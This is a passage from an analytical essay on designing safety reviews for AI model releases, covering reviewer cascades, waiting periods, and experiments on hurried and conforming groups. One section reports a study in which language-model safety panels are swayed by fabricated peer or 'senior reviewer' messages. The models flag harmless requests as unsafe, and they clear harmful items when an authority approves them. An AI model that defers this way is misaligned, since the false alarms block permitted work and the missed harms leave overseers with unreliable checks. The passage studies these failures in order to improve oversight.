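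In the simulation, insiders made security worse as the number of guards grew, partly because managers couldn't supervise the larger force as closely. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the insider problem. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to a common-mode error but did not make it backfire by itself. Because the simulation uses Sagan's own assumptions, it can show that his argument is consistent but not that guards really behave this way.

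All three have rough counterparts in a release decision. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak it. A chief executive who trusts the second review might approve a riskier model or a tighter schedule. Shirking seems the closest fit. The first committee can approve the release more readily because someone else will review it in two weeks, and the second can review it less carefully because capable colleagues have already approved it.

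In the example, two reviews catch no more unsafe models than one careful review if each reviewer lets through about 45 per cent of them instead of 20, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. That is a big drop in care, but a smaller one is enough when the reviewers' errors are correlated. At ρ = 0.5, two reviews lose their advantage once each reviewer passes 31 per cent.

Two reviews let through more unsafe models than one careful review only if both reviewers relax. A model has to pass both reviews, so if either reviewer still passes only 20 per cent of unsafe models, no more than 20 per cent get through, however correlated their judgements are. It is therefore worth keeping one reviewer careful, for example by telling the second group to judge the model as if nobody had reviewed it before.

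*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) sets out the numbers behind Sagan's shirking model. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two stop 84 per cent of attacks, three stop 83 per cent, and the share keeps falling as more are added. Adding a second guard therefore helps even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption.

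Bunn then multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every new colleague, instead of subtracting 15 points, and the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. It peaked considerably higher than in Sagan's version and then declined slowly. Bunn thinks multiplying is more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently don't find them useless. He objects more to the lack of published data on how much guards shirk, which leaves the shape of the curve unknown.

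If the two release reviewers each became 15 percentage points worse at catching unsafe models, each would pass 35 per cent of them. With unrelated errors, 1.2 missed risks would remain, still fewer than the 2 left by one careful review. With errors correlated at ρ = 0.5, 2.4 would remain, so adding the second review would have made the company less safe. Neither moderate reliance nor moderate correlation does this much damage by itself.

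Backup can also make people braver. Bunn cites interviews in which some guards said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and he expects a larger force would make them more willing to fight. Similarly, a tester who expects to be overruled on the day might object more openly if she knew another body would read her objection.

Because data are lacking, Bunn suggests using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to measure how a guard force's size affects its performance, with people outside the force designing the exercises. An AI company could similarly give both groups of reviewers the files of models with known dangers and count how often each group catches them. It could tell some reviewers that another group would check their work and tell others that nobody would. A few dozen such files would give rough estimates of p and ρ, and of how much reviewers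 rely on each other. Researchers have already measured how double checks perform in medicine, where they are routine.

### Approvals that feed on earlier approvals

Reviewers can also copy each other without being lazy or timid. In 1992 economists working independently showed that sensible people may ignore their own evidence once they have seen what others chose. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, equally reliable for all. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

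She goes to A. The second person infers her tip, which cancels out his own, so he falls back on the 51 per cent and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position he was in and also goes to A. All 100 people end up in A, though their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own tip regardless, the third would have had two tips for B against one for A, and everyone after her would have gone to B.

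Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this an informational cascade. It begins when a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on her own information. To apply their simplest model to a release decision, suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. A reviewer who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin to decide how to vote.

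Suppose the first two reviewers have approved, and the third has evidence that the model is unsafe. She can reason as follows:

1. The first reviewer approved, so his evidence was favourable. The chance of that is 0.7 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe.
2. The second reviewer would approve if her evidence was favourable. If it was unfavourable, it cancelled out the first reviewer's and she tossed a coin. Her chance of approving was therefore 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85 if the model is safe, and 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65 if it is unsafe.
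3. The chance of two approvals is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 for a safe model and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 for an unsafe one, so the approvals favour safety by about 3.05 to 1.
4. The third reviewer's own evidence favours danger by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1.
5. Dividing 3.05 by 2.33 leaves odds of about 1.31 to 1 that the model is safe, a probability of 57 per cent.

The third reviewer should approve, even though her own evidence is against it. The fourth knows that the third would have approved whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her vote and has the same calculation to make. The same is true of every later reviewer, so twenty approvals provide no more evidence than the first two.

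When reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time decide in turn and can see earlier decisions, there is a 19.5 per cent chance that the first two approve an unsafe model and everyone else follows. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third has only their own judgement to go on, as the first did. With enough reviewers, the group settles on the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person alone. If they voted in secret and the majority decided, three reviewers would be right 78 per cent of the time and eleven 92 per cent.

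The result does not require even odds, which look unrealistic because most models that reach a release committee are probably safe. It holds whenever a reviewer with no evidence would be undecided between approving and holding. For example, this is true if nine models in ten are safe and the company considers a missed risk nine times as bad as a needless hold. Two approvals then still outweigh a third reviewer's doubt. If the starting odds already favour approval, a cascade can begin with the first reviewer.

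These reviewers aren't trying to please anyone, unlike the close-knit groups Janis described. A leader who makes it safe to dissent won't help if the doubters have rationally given up their doubts. Banerjee finds that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. In a release review, that would mean hiding the first vote.

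In Banerjee's model, herding does no harm when only two people decide, because the second makes the best use of what she sees and nobody comes after her to be misled. A single second reviewer with the final say could therefore look at the first verdict without harm. But if the company requires two approvals and treats them as separate pieces of evidence, showing the second reviewer the first vote makes her approval weaker evidence. In the 70 per cent example, an unsafe model gets both approvals 19.5 per cent of the time if she sees the first vote and 9 per cent if she doesn't. Hiding the vote also reduces the share of safe models that get both approvals, from 59.5 per cent to 49 per cent. Unrelated errors likewise make both safe and unsafe models less likely to be approved.

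Career concerns are another reason to hide it. Banerjee contrasts his model with an earlier one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people gain by convincing a superior that they know what they are doing, so herding can arise with only two people. A reviewer at an AI company who wants the chief executive to think well of her judgement is arguably more like the people in that model than like Banerjee's diner choosing a restaurant.

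The company should show the second reviewers the evidence but withhold the first group's verdict until they have written down their own. They could read all the test reports and the first group's technical notes. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model, in which people see only the actions of those ahead of them, with a version in which people also see those predecessors' private signals. In that version, contrary signals accumulate where everyone can see them, and a long enough run eventually changes what people do.

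Only approved models reach a delayed second review, so the second reviewers know the first verdict as soon as the file arrives. The company could avoid this problem by asking the second group for a written opinion before the first group votes, or by also sending it some rejected models without identifying them. Including rejected models would also catch some that were held back needlessly. Neither method works if the same people sit on both reviews, because they know how they voted the first time.

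Researchers have studied whether real committees vote like this by looking for herding among the expert panels that advise on new drugs.

### What waiting adds

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. Suppose a reviewer has seen twenty approvals, and then a new public test result, as reliable as one reviewer's evidence, points to danger. Before she considers her own evidence, the odds that the model is safe fall from 3.05:1 to 1.31:1. If her own evidence also points to danger, the probability that the model is safe falls to 36 per cent, and she should vote to hold it despite the twenty approvals. This fragility is perhaps the best formal argument for combining a second review with a structured delay, since the delay gives such results time to appear.

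How often they appear depends on testing. Suppose a model has a hidden fault and continued testing exposes it at a constant rate of 10 per cent a week. The chance of finding it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where e is about 2.718. For three periods that AI companies have used or proposed, that gives:

| Wait | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 18% |
| Six weeks | 45% |
| 90 days | 72% |

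If nobody is testing, or if the tests can't detect the fault, the rate is zero and so is every figure in the right-hand column, however long the wait. A company's promise to wait 14 days therefore gives little assurance unless it also says who will test the model during that time.

These figures allow a rough comparison between waiting and adding a second review. In the running example, a second review with ρ = 0.5 stops 40 per cent of the unsafe models that the first review passed. Testing at 10 per cent a week takes about five weeks to do as well, and a 14-day wait alone would catch less than half as many. However, the second review stops about four safe models by mistake, while the wait delays every approved model by a fortnight. With faster testing, or reviewers who think more alike, waiting would catch more unsafe models than the second review. The calculation leaves out any improvement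 in how people judge the results they already have. Such an improvement would lower p for unsafe models, and only experiments can measure it.

A further week is worth waiting if the harm it can be expected to avert exceeds its cost:

q × r × H > C.

Here q is the chance that the approved model has a serious hidden fault, and r is the chance that a week's testing would expose such a fault. H is the harm avoided by finding the fault before release, and C is the cost of a week's delay. H excludes harm that would happen anyway, and is smaller if the company could find the fault soon after launch and withdraw the model in time.

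In the example, one review approves 83 models, of which 2 are unsafe, so q is about 2.4 per cent. Allowing for compounding within the week, the first week of testing has a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing the fault in an unsafe model. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.23 per cent, so waiting the week is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 440 times the cost of the delay. If a week's delay costs $10 million, the harm has to exceed about $4.4 billion.

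Each extra week of waiting is harder to justify, because testing that finds nothing is evidence that the model is safe. After six such weeks, q falls to about 1.3 per cent, and the harm must be around 790 times the cost of a week's delay to justify a seventh. A long fixed wait is therefore harder to defend than a short one, unless testing starts slowly or the possible harm is very large.

Companies and the public will also disagree about how much harm would justify waiting. The company bears nearly all of C, in lost sales, but other people would bear much of H. If a company expected to pay for a tenth of the harm its model caused, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would wait only if the total harm exceeded $44 billion. Even if its calculation were correct, it could release too early from everyone else's point of view. This is an argument for a rule that someone outside the company sets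 or enforces.

A competitor's release raises C, because customers may go to the rival while the company waits. It can also lower H. If the rival's model has the same dangerous ability, and half the harm would happen anyway, the bar doubles to about 880 times the weekly cost. OpenAI's provision for relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release rests on something like this reasoning. The reasoning doesn't apply to faults specific to one company's model, such as a tendency to break out of its testing environment, because a rival's release doesn't make those less harmful.

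The effect on C can also favour waiting. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million weekly cost comes from customers who leave for a rival. If the rival must also wait 14 days after its own approvals, those customers have less reason to move, and the weekly cost could fall to around $2 million. The harm needed to justify the first week would then drop from $4.4 billion to less than $900 million, with no change in the tests, the reviewers or the model.

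## Experiments on hurried and conforming groups

Psychologists can test whether hurry damages group judgement by giving small groups a problem with a known right answer and rushing half of the groups. A type of problem called a hidden profile suits release decisions well. The experimenter splits the facts among the members so that each person's share points to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what they know. Sunstein and Hastie's imaginary product launch, where only two people out of ten have the evidence that it will fail, has the same structure.

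### Choosing a drug against the clock

Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, put 354 communication students at Michigan State University into 118 groups of three. Each group played managers choosing which of two imaginary cholesterol drugs to sell. Drug B was better on the full list of facts, with 12 advantages and 9 drawbacks, while Drug A had 9 advantages and 12 drawbacks. Of 49 other students who read the whole list, 82 per cent preferred B.

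Each member of the three-person groups saw only part of the information about two drugs. All three got the same six advantages of Drug A and six drawbacks of Drug B. Bowman divided B's 12 advantages and A's 12 drawbacks among them, so each member had four of each that the others lacked. A therefore looked better on every sheet, and 87 per cent of members preferred it before they talked.

Bowman then offered the groups a prize draw worth $20 a person. He told half of them that only the fastest correct groups would enter the draw, and gave them a stopwatch. He told the others that only accuracy counted and that they could take their time. During the discussion, some groups also had to rely on memory, some kept their sheets, and some got new sheets that underlined the facts only they had.

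| What members had during discussion | Hurried groups that chose the better drug | Unhurried groups that chose the better drug |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 19% | 20% |
| Their fact sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Sheets underlining the facts only they had | 43% | 71% |

Across all groups, 27 per cent of the hurried and 45 per cent of the unhurried chose the better drug. If hurry made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The gaps within single rows are much less certain because each row has few groups, with only 14 hurried and 14 unhurried in the bottom one. So the experiment supports the claim that hurry did harm, but provides little evidence about when it does the most.

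In 2012, Bowman and his supervisor, Gwen Wittenbaum, published an experiment with the same design as *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups*. They found the same overall result and reported that the harm was greater when groups had the information in front of them. The thesis and the article probably use the same data, so it is safer to count them as one experiment.

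The unhurried groups talked for about 12 minutes on average and the hurried ones for less than four. Groups that talked longer were right more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.37. This doesn't prove that the extra talk helped, because a group in which somebody has spotted a problem will have more to talk about. Members of hurried groups said they had spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew, but Bowman did not check this by counting what they said on the recordings.

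More than half of the unhurried groups still chose the worse drug. Underlining the facts that appeared on only one person's sheet seems to have helped about as much as removing the hurry, since hurried groups with underlined sheets did nearly as well as unhurried groups with plain ones. A release committee could do something similar with little effort by having each tester list, before the meeting, the results that nobody else has seen.

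### What hurried groups leave out

The usual explanation is the Attentional Focus Model, which Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed in 1992 and discussed again in *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (2004). When time is short, group members concentrate on whatever seems central to finishing the task and ignore the rest. This helps when what seems central is enough to solve the problem, because the group wastes less time, but the group misses any answer that depends on something that looks marginal. Facts that everybody knows will often seem central, since anyone can raise them and everyone else can confirm them. In a release meeting, the summary scores would seem central for this reason, while one tester's odd transcript from a cyber test would not.

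Hurry could do this damage while people are reading, by keeping them from taking in the marginal facts, or later, while they are talking. Researchers separated the two possibilities by putting people under time pressure before they read the information for a group decision. Hurried people remembered as much as unhurried people before the discussion, but hurried groups used a narrower range of information during it, apparently because members left out what they judged less important. This is fairly encouraging for a second review, because someone in the group still remembers the missing facts.

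After each group had made its choice, Bowman asked the members individually which drug they now preferred. In hurried groups with plain fact sheets, 32 per cent of members chose the better drug, compared with 23 per cent of the groups. In the other two kinds of hurried group, the difference was less than two percentage points. Few members, then, were holding back a correct opinion that the group had overruled. If those groups had met again and somebody had asked for remaining doubts, as Janis advised, members would have had few to report. A chair who asked "What do you know that nobody has mentioned?" might have learned more.

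Earlier experiments with the same kind of task gave mixed results. In *Group decision making*, Kelly and Karau (1999) varied how strongly the members' fact sheets favoured the wrong drug. By Bowman's account, time pressure made groups do worse when members leaned mildly towards the wrong drug. It seemed to help when they leaned strongly towards it, but this result was not statistically significant. In his doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau found that time pressure led to poorer decisions only when members began with a strong consensus for the wrong drug. Bowman, who also started his groups with a strong wrong consensus, found harm too.

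Bowman suggests why Kelly and Karau's result might differ from the other two. Kelly and Karau asked the hurried groups to imagine a stressful team that had to decide quickly, which made people feel only slightly more rushed than the unhurried groups. They also asked the hurried groups to imagine reporting to the company president, which could have made them more careful. Bowman's criticism is plausible, and in the other two experiments hurry hurt groups that started out confidently wrong. A release committee should worry about this case most, because hurry is most likely to lead to a launch when everybody favours it at the start.

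The Attentional Focus Model could explain either outcome, because one can conclude afterward that the unshared facts stood out to hurried groups that did well and the shared facts to those that did badly. Bowman concedes that the model can't predict which facts a group will find important. It is more useful for describing how hurried groups go wrong than for predicting whether a given deadline will do harm.

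### When a deadline does no harm

Hurry helped Kelly and Karau's groups when members had all the facts and already leaned towards the right drug. Most models that reach a release committee may be similar cases, with nothing wrong that a longer discussion would find. A deadline would then let the group finish sooner without making its decision less accurate.

A moderate deadline may even improve the work. Baumann (1998), in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups*, reports that Karau and Kelly's original 1992 experiment gave groups different amounts of time and found that those with a moderate amount performed best. He notes that a shorter limit also makes a task harder, so the poor results of the groups with the least time could come mostly from difficulty rather than pressure.

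In his own test, Baumann seated three people together to solve anagrams separately. Everyone had the same amount of time, but some got three-quarters as many anagrams as the average person could finish, some got about as many, and some got one and a half times as many. People solved the largest share of their anagrams with the middle list, even after Baumann adjusted for how difficult they found the task and how hard they tried. But they never had to reach a decision together, so the results could reflect how individuals handle pressure and provide little evidence of how it affects a discussion.

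Moderate time pressure isn't always best for group work. In *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups*, groups worked on a logic problem under three levels of time pressure. The quality of their answers differed at every level, but it did not follow the predicted pattern of rising and then falling as pressure increased. *Time pressure influence on group work by task type and communication channel*, a Spanish experiment with 124 people, found that the effect depended on the kind of task and on how members communicated. A company therefore can't assume that an ideal amount of pressure exists for safety reviews, or that its launch schedule would provide it.

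Bowman's review of earlier work includes several studies in which time limits did no visible harm. Mock juries went through much the same decision process under different limits. Product-development teams under time pressure did not make lower-quality products. Other experimenters lengthened discussions by having people sit instead of stand, or by telling them to value accuracy, but the choices were no better. These results weaken the case that a two-week wait will improve judgement simply by giving people more time.

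Still, most of the evidence goes the other way. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a literature review, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance because people explore less and fall back on familiar methods. It treats lower quality as a tradeoff for speed and distinguishes quality from productivity, which also accounts for the time people spend. A committee that makes slightly worse decisions in a third of the time could be more productive. That tradeoff is sensible for choosing office furniture, but not when an error could seriously harm people outside the company.

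None of these groups faced quite the same time pressure as a release committee. Bowman's students could read all their material in one sitting, and his hurried groups averaged only about 3 on a nine-point scale of anxiety and stress. A committee may have hundreds of pages of results to read, some of which arrive the night before. But its members are experts who have done this before, and they have more at stake than a share in a prize draw. Karau and Kelly describe the research on time pressure in groups as small but growing. It supports a general concern about hurried reviews much better than it supports a delay of any particular number of days.

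### Whether hurry makes people agree

Hurry and conformity may reinforce each other, since agreeing is the quickest way to end a meeting. In *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) studied the need for closure, the wish for a definite answer instead of uncertainty. They had groups of four students act as a company committee dividing a cash reward among deserving employees, filmed the meetings and coded what people said.

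In the first of two studies by De Grada and colleagues, time pressure created part of the need for closure. Hurried groups spent more of the meeting on the task and less on friendly remarks, which isn't obviously bad. The second study compared groups of people whose personalities gave them a high or a low need for closure. In the high-need groups, members faced more pressure to conform, and a few people did more of the talking. The conformity result comes from this second study, which sorted people by personality, though people sometimes cite the paper as showing that deadlines cause conformity.

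*Groups as epistemic providers* (2006) makes the broader claim that a high need for closure, whether it comes from personality or circumstances, leads groups to press for uniform opinion, support autocratic leaders and reject people who disagree. Kearney (2022), in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*, builds on this theory to argue that time pressure stops diverse teams from using their members' different perspectives. If so, a company that puts people from several fields on its committee could lose much of the benefit by rushing them.

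The experiments that Bowman summarises provide more direct evidence. Hurried groups deferred more to a leader, shared speaking time less equally and voiced agreement sooner. On problems with a correct answer, they relied more on social pressure and less on argument. So hurry probably increases conformity in some groups, though each finding comes from a separate experiment with its own task.

### Public agreement and private belief

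Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity in the 1950s, without putting participants under time pressure. He asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same, plainly wrong answer. People almost never made this mistake when alone, but many went along with the actors at least some of the time.

Judging the length of a line is easy and nothing depends on the answer, whereas a release decision is both hard and important. In 1996, Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman varied both difficulty and importance by asking people to pick a culprit from a line-up after actors had agreed on the wrong person. Telling people that the task was important made them conform less when the faces were easy to recognise, but more when they had seen the faces only briefly. People who care about being right will trust their own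 judgement if they can see clearly, and will otherwise rely on others.

A safety committee often has to work from ambiguous evidence. Its members may have to decide whether a model failed a dangerous task because it couldn't do it or because the testers gave it poor tools. In such cases, telling members how much depends on the answer may make them rely more on each other's judgment. Executives who open the meeting by stressing the stakes could weaken the independence they want, unless they also give members better evidence.

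Psychologists have long distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Under normative influence, people say what the others say to be accepted or to avoid trouble, though they may privately disagree. Under informational influence, they treat the others' opinions as evidence and change their own. Both look the same in a show of hands, but a second review can reduce normative influence much more than informational influence.

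Suppose a tester has a doubt but votes for release because her manager is watching. Two weeks later she still has the doubt, and a secret ballot or a private interview could bring it out. If she instead voted for release because five capable colleagues seemed sure, she may now think she misread the result. Asking her again in private would then get the same answer. Somebody has to show her that the five had no evidence of their own, or take her original notes to a reviewer who has not heard them argue. The same holds in the cascade models, where people reason perfectly well, and Baron and his colleagues' results suggest that it will matter most for hard, important decisions.

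Companies could tell whether members conform because of social pressure or because they are persuaded by having them record their judgements before the meeting, at the vote and privately afterwards. If a member dropped a doubt at the vote but reported it again afterwards, that would point to social pressure. If the doubt never came back, that would suggest the discussion had persuaded the member, whether for good reasons or bad. Bowman did roughly this with his drug groups, using questionnaires before and after.

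### How much of groupthink survives

In Janis's full theory, isolation, stress and a forceful leader push a close-knit group into groupthink, which leads to a bad decision. Bowman counts time pressure among the stresses, and in some later versions of the theory it is one of the main causes.

Experiments have mostly tested parts of Janis's model and rarely the whole. James Esser reviewed the first 25 years of research in 1998 and found little consistent support for the full model. The evidence was weakest for the claim Janis emphasized most, that close-knit groups are prone to groupthink. Experiments on directive leaders supported him better, since groups tend to discuss fewer alternatives when their leader announces a preference early.

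Some findings in Bowman's review contradict the idea that closeness is dangerous. Groups whose members already knew each other were more likely to share facts that only one member had. In another study, commitment to a common task seemed to protect teams from the effects of time pressure. Friends may find it easier than strangers to tell each other they are wrong. Janis could reply that laboratory groups, even groups of friends, never develop the loyalty of a president's inner circle, and that experiments with students cannot reproduce the conditions of the Bay of Pigs. That is fair, but it means his main evidence is still the historical cases from which he drew the theory.

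In another experiment that Bowman cites, groups with a norm of being critical gave more weight to facts that only one member knew and solved the hidden profile more often, which supports Janis's practical advice. That advice doesn't depend on the rest of his theory, because leaders can silence people and groups can overlook what only one member knows even when their members aren't especially close. So a company shouldn't expect to fix its safety reviews by staffing them with people who barely know each other. Sunstein and Hastie's advice that leaders hold back their own view at first has better support.

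### Panels of language models

A company might also use AI models in a safety review, for example by having several read test transcripts and vote on which are dangerous. Such panels can conform too. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small, freely downloadable language models on 200 items from each of six collections of prompts, dialogues and described actions. Each model first judged alone whether an item was safe, then judged it again after reading a message in which six invented colleagues all gave the wrong answer. In a comparison condition, the colleagues abstained. Hu and Qu counted an item as flagged if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

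| What the models read first | Safe items flagged by the average model | Safe items flagged by the panel | Harmful items missed by the average model | Harmful items missed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Six colleagues give the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

By voting, the panel raised fewer false alarms than its average member when colleagues were silent, but it flagged every safe item in all six collections when colleagues were wrong. One of these items was a question about how to gut a fish, which all six models had classified as safe when they judged it alone.

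A majority vote corrects mistakes only when most of the voters are right. When the average model wrongly flags 87.5 per cent of safe items, the majority is almost certain to flag a safe item too. Hu and Qu could predict the panel's result from each model's error rate, without assuming any further correlation between the models' mistakes. A company could therefore choose models whose errors are unrelated in ordinary testing, and one misleading message could still make them all fail together.

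The models switched towards caution much more often than away from it. When the colleagues disagreed with a model's "safe" verdict, it switched to "unsafe" about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for switches from "unsafe" to "safe". In a release review, this would mostly produce needless holds. Missed harm rose slightly overall, but the results varied between collections. The panel's misses rose from 3.2 to 11.8 per cent in the collection of everyday moral choices and fell in another.

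Another of Hu and Qu's tests seems more relevant to a delayed second review, where the reviewers look at a model that a senior committee has already approved. Any pressure on them is therefore towards "safe" and comes from people with authority. When a single "senior reviewer" called a harmful item safe, one of the six models tested reversed 99 per cent of its correct verdicts, another reversed 76 per cent, two reversed about a third, and two reversed none. Hu and Qu don't give a panel result for this test, but if the six models switched independently at those rates, a panel that had unanimously flagged a harmful item would clear it a little over 40 per cent of the time. This rough calculation suggests that a boss's approval could cause missed risks, whereas a crowd of equals mostly caused false alarms.

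These models are much weaker than the ones a frontier company would use. Hu and Qu also tried the message from wrong colleagues on four OpenAI models, with about 40 safe items from each of three collections. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct verdict, and GPT-4o mini changed 78 to 95 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8 to 20 per cent, but the newer GPT-5.4 mini changed 12 to 58 per cent. Newer models aren't reliably more independent, so a company would have to test the ones it plans to use.

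The results don't transfer to human committees. The models had no careers to protect and no real colleagues to disappoint, and they read a block of text where a person would sit through a meeting. Adding six colleagues who said nothing raised the average model's false-alarm rate from 36 to 56.5 per cent, which would be a very strange reaction in a person. Sorting short texts into safe and unsafe is also unlike weighing a whole body of evidence about a model.

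Telling models afterwards to think independently restored only 44 per cent of the changed verdicts in the one model that Hu and Qu could measure reliably. They suggest keeping each model's information separate, or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after a shared message, but they haven't tested either. The reasons for hiding the first verdict from human reviewers also apply to models, and the company should remove the committee members' names and titles from the file as well.

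## Experiments on waiting and judging again

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on Janis's second-chance meeting, comparing groups that reconsider a preliminary decision at a later meeting with groups that don't. Such an experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues produced the poor decisions associated with groupthink by giving groups a label, which made them more cohesive, and threatening their members' self-esteem. Researchers could call half of such groups back a week later and ask for their remaining doubts.

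Cardella and Chiu (2012), in *Stackelberg in the lab*, studied group decisions and cooling-off periods using a market game in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Players have to anticipate a competitor, which differs from a release committee's task of finding out whether something is true.

Other experiments each test one part of the idea. In them, people answered the same question twice, solved problems alone between looks at each other's work, took breaks from negotiations, or waited ten minutes before deciding. Some measured whether the second answer was closer to the truth, but others measured only whether people changed their minds, which is weaker evidence for a safety rule.

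### One person guessing twice

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Some had to give a second, different guess immediately, and others three weeks later. None of them knew beforehand that they would have to guess again. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Leuven and registered their plan before collecting data.

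The table shows the average squared error, which counts one bad miss more heavily than several small ones. Lower is better.

| Experiment | Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of the two averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
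| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average of the two guesses beat the first guess every time. In Vul and Pashler's data, averaging cut the error by 8 per cent when the second guess came immediately and by 18 per cent when it came three weeks later, so waiting seemed to double the benefit. In the replication the cuts were 8 and 10 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the average is compared with the second guess instead, the delay helped in the replication but had not clearly helped in the original study. Steegen and colleagues therefore call the evidence on delay mixed.

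Their own comparison is also a weak test of waiting, because they recruited the two groups differently. The students who guessed again immediately took part in a supervised laboratory for course credit, while those who waited answered online for a chance to win cinema tickets. The online group's first guesses, made before the delay, were already more accurate.

The practical gains are small. Even in Vul and Pashler's delayed condition, averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error only from about 23 percentage points to about 21.

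The second guess was worse than the first in every row, which is a problem for a delayed second review. All of the benefit came from averaging the two guesses. A release committee that replaced its old opinion with its new one would lose that benefit and might do slightly worse than if it had never reconsidered. But a committee with two more weeks of test results is in a better position than the participants, who had no new information and were forced by the instructions to change an answer that was already their best guess.

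Herzog and Hertwig (2009) explain in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* that averaging two guesses helps most when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an AI model would succeed at a dangerous task 40 per cent of the time, and a reviewer first guesses 50. If her second guess is 60, the average is 55, which is worse than her first guess. If her second guess is 20, the average is 35, only 5 points off, even though the second guess was twice as wrong as the first. When the second guess falls on the other side of the truth, averaging improves on the first guess as long as the second is less than three times as wrong.

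Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way. To get the benefit, a company would have to ask each reviewer for a probability, ask again later without showing her the first figure, and average the two.

### Waiting compared with asking someone else

A Dutch casino chain provided a much larger test of delay. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a plastic container shaped like a champagne glass, with a €100,000 prize each year for the closest guess. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these guesses, many from people who had entered more than once.

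When a visitor entered two guesses at the same time, the squared error of their average was 16 to 18 per cent lower than the mean squared error of the separate guesses. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30 per cent. The correlation between the two guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5 as the gap grew, presumably because people had forgotten some of what led them to the first one. Visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. But the pattern was similar in all three years, and this is stronger evidence that delay helps than the small laboratory experiments provide.

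Asking another person helped much more. Averaging ten guesses from one visitor was still less accurate than averaging one guess each from two visitors. To see why, divide each person's error into three parts:

1. a bias that everybody shares, μ;
2. a personal bias, which differs between people with variance τ²;
3. random noise, which differs between one person's guesses with variance σ².

Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise, leaving an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess each from T people shrinks both the noise and the personal biases, leaving μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

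T = 1 + σ²/τ².

In the casino data, the variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise, so unlimited guesses from one person were worth about as much as single guesses from 1.5 people. This calculation leaves out anything people learned between guesses. With learning included, and with typical gaps of more than six days, the figure was between 1.9 and 2.5 people.

For a company, this favours asking different people today over calling the same committee back in two weeks, but neither option can correct an error that everybody shares. In 2015 more than 160,000 visitors took part, and the geometric mean of their guesses was still 86 per cent too high.

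Van Dolder and van den Assem also found that five guesses made within about half a day of each other were about as good as, or better than, two guesses made more than six days apart. A company in a hurry could therefore recover some of the benefit of waiting by having reviewers rate the same evidence several times in a day. But this would be tedious, and it's harder for reviewers to make a fresh judgment about a 200-page test report they read an hour ago than to make a fresh guess about the number of pearls in a glass.

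### Assuming that the first answer was wrong

If waiting works by making people draw on different knowledge, a good instruction might have the same effect immediately. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply guessed again. The others saw each of their first guesses and had to assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a new one.

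Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 per cent for the students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 per cent for those who had looked for mistakes. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1 per cent, so looking for mistakes gave a bit more than half the benefit of asking a second person. However, 12 of the 50 students told to look for mistakes became less accurate.

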